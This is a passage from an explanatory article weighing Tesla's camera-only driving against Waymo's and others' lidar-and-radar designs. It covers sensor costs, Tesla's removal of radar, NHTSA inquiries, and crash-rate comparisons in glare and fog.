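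The gap between cameras and lidar is now smaller than in these figures. BEVDet is an early design, and SparseDrive, a later camera network, scores 0.415 on nuScenes overall. All three detectors score low at night partly because some kinds of object rarely appear in the night scenes. nuScenes has no separate category for glare, and darkness is only a partial substitute. The result concerns lidar, so it does not show how much an ordinary car radar would add.

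### Cost

In 2019, by Miller's estimates, a Waymo carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Tesla also expected cheap hardware to improve its software, because more cars would record more driving for training its networks. Tesla had already collected over a billion miles with Autopilot, compared with about ten million for Waymo.

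The price of lidar has since fallen sharply. Miller puts a well-known unit at $75,000 in 2007 and automotive units at about $500 at production volumes by 2020. He cites projections that a full set of sensors with several lidars may add $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030. Waymo has also cut the number of sensors. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its sixth-generation system, which the company says has less than half as many cameras as before.

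If a robotaxi lasts, say, 300,000 miles, $100,000 of equipment costs 33 cents a mile and $3,000 costs one cent. Equipment could decide whether a taxi business made money at the old price, but probably not at the new one. The new price still matters to a company that sells millions of private cars and expects many buyers never to pay for automated driving.

Karpathy also objected that lidar commits a company to building and maintaining detailed maps of every road. But a car can use lidar to measure its surroundings without a stored map.

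### Why Tesla removed radar

In April 2021, Musk argued that vision is far more precise than radar and that Tesla should concentrate on it instead of combining the two. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that the company announced in May that it would leave radar out of Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. An update later switched off the radar in older cars that had one.

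Karpathy presented the technical case that June. He said that the camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". He compared the new software with the older system that combined both sensors. Under hard braking, the radar repeatedly lost and regained the car ahead, and near a bridge it caused false slowdowns. The older system detected a stationary vehicle at 110 metres, while the camera-only software began to slow for it at 180. These cases illustrate the direction and stationary-object problems described above, but Cadence points out that Karpathy was unlikely to show one in which the radar did better. He gave no results specifically for glare or fog, though some of his clips showed detection continuing to work through dust and snow.

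According to Electrek, some Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change, warning that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes, but he overruled them. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, has published private messages in which Musk conceded that vision combined with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision". Musk argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made things worse. Lambert replied that high-definition radars were already available, and says Musk did not respond to this.

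In these messages, Musk objected to poor radar, a problem that better radar would solve. That is hard to reconcile with his public statement in 2025 that any disagreement between sensors adds risk, which would apply to good radar and to lidar as well.

Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023, in the newer Hardware 4 cars, and fed its data into the driving network. NHTSA, which has reviewed Tesla's documents, wrote in March 2026 that FSD relies exclusively on cameras. NHTSA is the better authority on this, and the cars may contain radar that FSD does not use.

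In the same investigation, Tesla privately gave NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us" in answer to the first round of questions. Its title became public only in the letter of 2 July 2026, in which NHTSA describes the document as apparently relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The agency asked for the e-mails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind it.

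The document's contents are not public. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. That is a fair guess, made more plausible by NHTSA's description, but the title would also fit an engineer's plea for keeping radar, a list of incidents from the years when cars still had it, or a joke about people who missed it. A measured comparison in fog would be strong evidence that Tesla knew what it was losing by dropping radar, while an argument without data would show only that someone objected.

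In the same letter, NHTSA also asked for any validation Tesla did in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 change, and this request may prove more useful. If Tesla ran the two systems side by side in those conditions, the results would directly answer a question that Karpathy's examples left open.

### What the two fleets have recorded

Waymo has by far the larger driverless record. Its September 2026 figures cover more than 270 million miles through the end of June. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

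The human benchmarks are for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles would normally include only about three. The figures also don't isolate the effect of lidar and radar, because Waymo differs from Tesla in its maps, software and separate safety checks too. They do show that a car with many sensors can be much safer than a person, which refutes the idea that sensor conflict is crippling.

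Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles by early 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. Many were trivial. Fortune (2026) lists two Teslas that backed into fixed objects at one and two miles an hour, and a bus that hit a stationary Tesla. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so the ratio is too harsh on Tesla, but the monitors may also have prevented some worse crashes. Fortune also lists a Tesla that hit a fixed object at 17 miles an hour while driving straight, which is harder to excuse. Tesla redacts the crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these cars failed to detect what they hit.

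By September 2026 Tesla was claiming a million miles without supervision, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. That is too few miles for a firm conclusion. Even if none of them had involved an injury crash, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three per million miles. That would be slightly better than the human benchmark of 3.8, but it would not show that Tesla matches Waymo's 0.7.

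On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody inside can take over if the cameras fail. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit does not concern perception.

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports that Tesla's Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the eight happened in driverless service, at no more than about eight kilometres an hour. The two crashes that involved injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. Neither report links any of the crashes to glare or fog.

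Tesla's figures for supervised FSD look much better. Miller cites about 2.9 million miles between major collisions, against 505,000 for the average American driver. But the FSD figure is for the system and a human driver together. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators also object that Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployment and other drivers' by whether a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole, much older American fleet. And it counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

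Most other developers of driverless cars still use more than one kind of sensor. Mobileye built its business on cameras and still uses mainly cameras and simple radar for driver assistance. Miller reports that Mobileye's robotaxi runs two systems in parallel, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. This design is meant to provide the independence assumed in the calculation above. Wayve, a British company, trains its network end to end from video much as Tesla does, but adds radar in some vehicles.

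### Sufficient in principle, and in present cars

A camera-only car can compensate for limited visibility by driving more slowly. If it can detect a stopped car only 30 metres ahead in fog, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from about 62 kilometres an hour. Careful drivers also slow down in fog. Cameras could therefore in principle be enough for a car to be at least as safe as a good driver, provided it can estimate accurately how far it can see and adjusts its speed accordingly.

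To stay safe, such a car would have to crawl or pull over in conditions that a car with radar could drive through, and crawling on a motorway can itself cause a crash. More sensors make this problem rarer but don't eliminate it. Miller describes a Waymo that found a safe place to stop in dense San Francisco fog and ended the trip there. Extra sensors help most when the view disappears too suddenly for the car to slow down first.

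Current camera-only cars have not met that condition. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that it could no longer see or warned the driver too late, so it could not have matched its speed to how far it could see. Photon counting may have helped since then, but Tesla has not published detection distances in glare or fog that would show this. The company now relies on cameras alone to carry passengers in a few cities, but still requires a driver to supervise every car it has sold.
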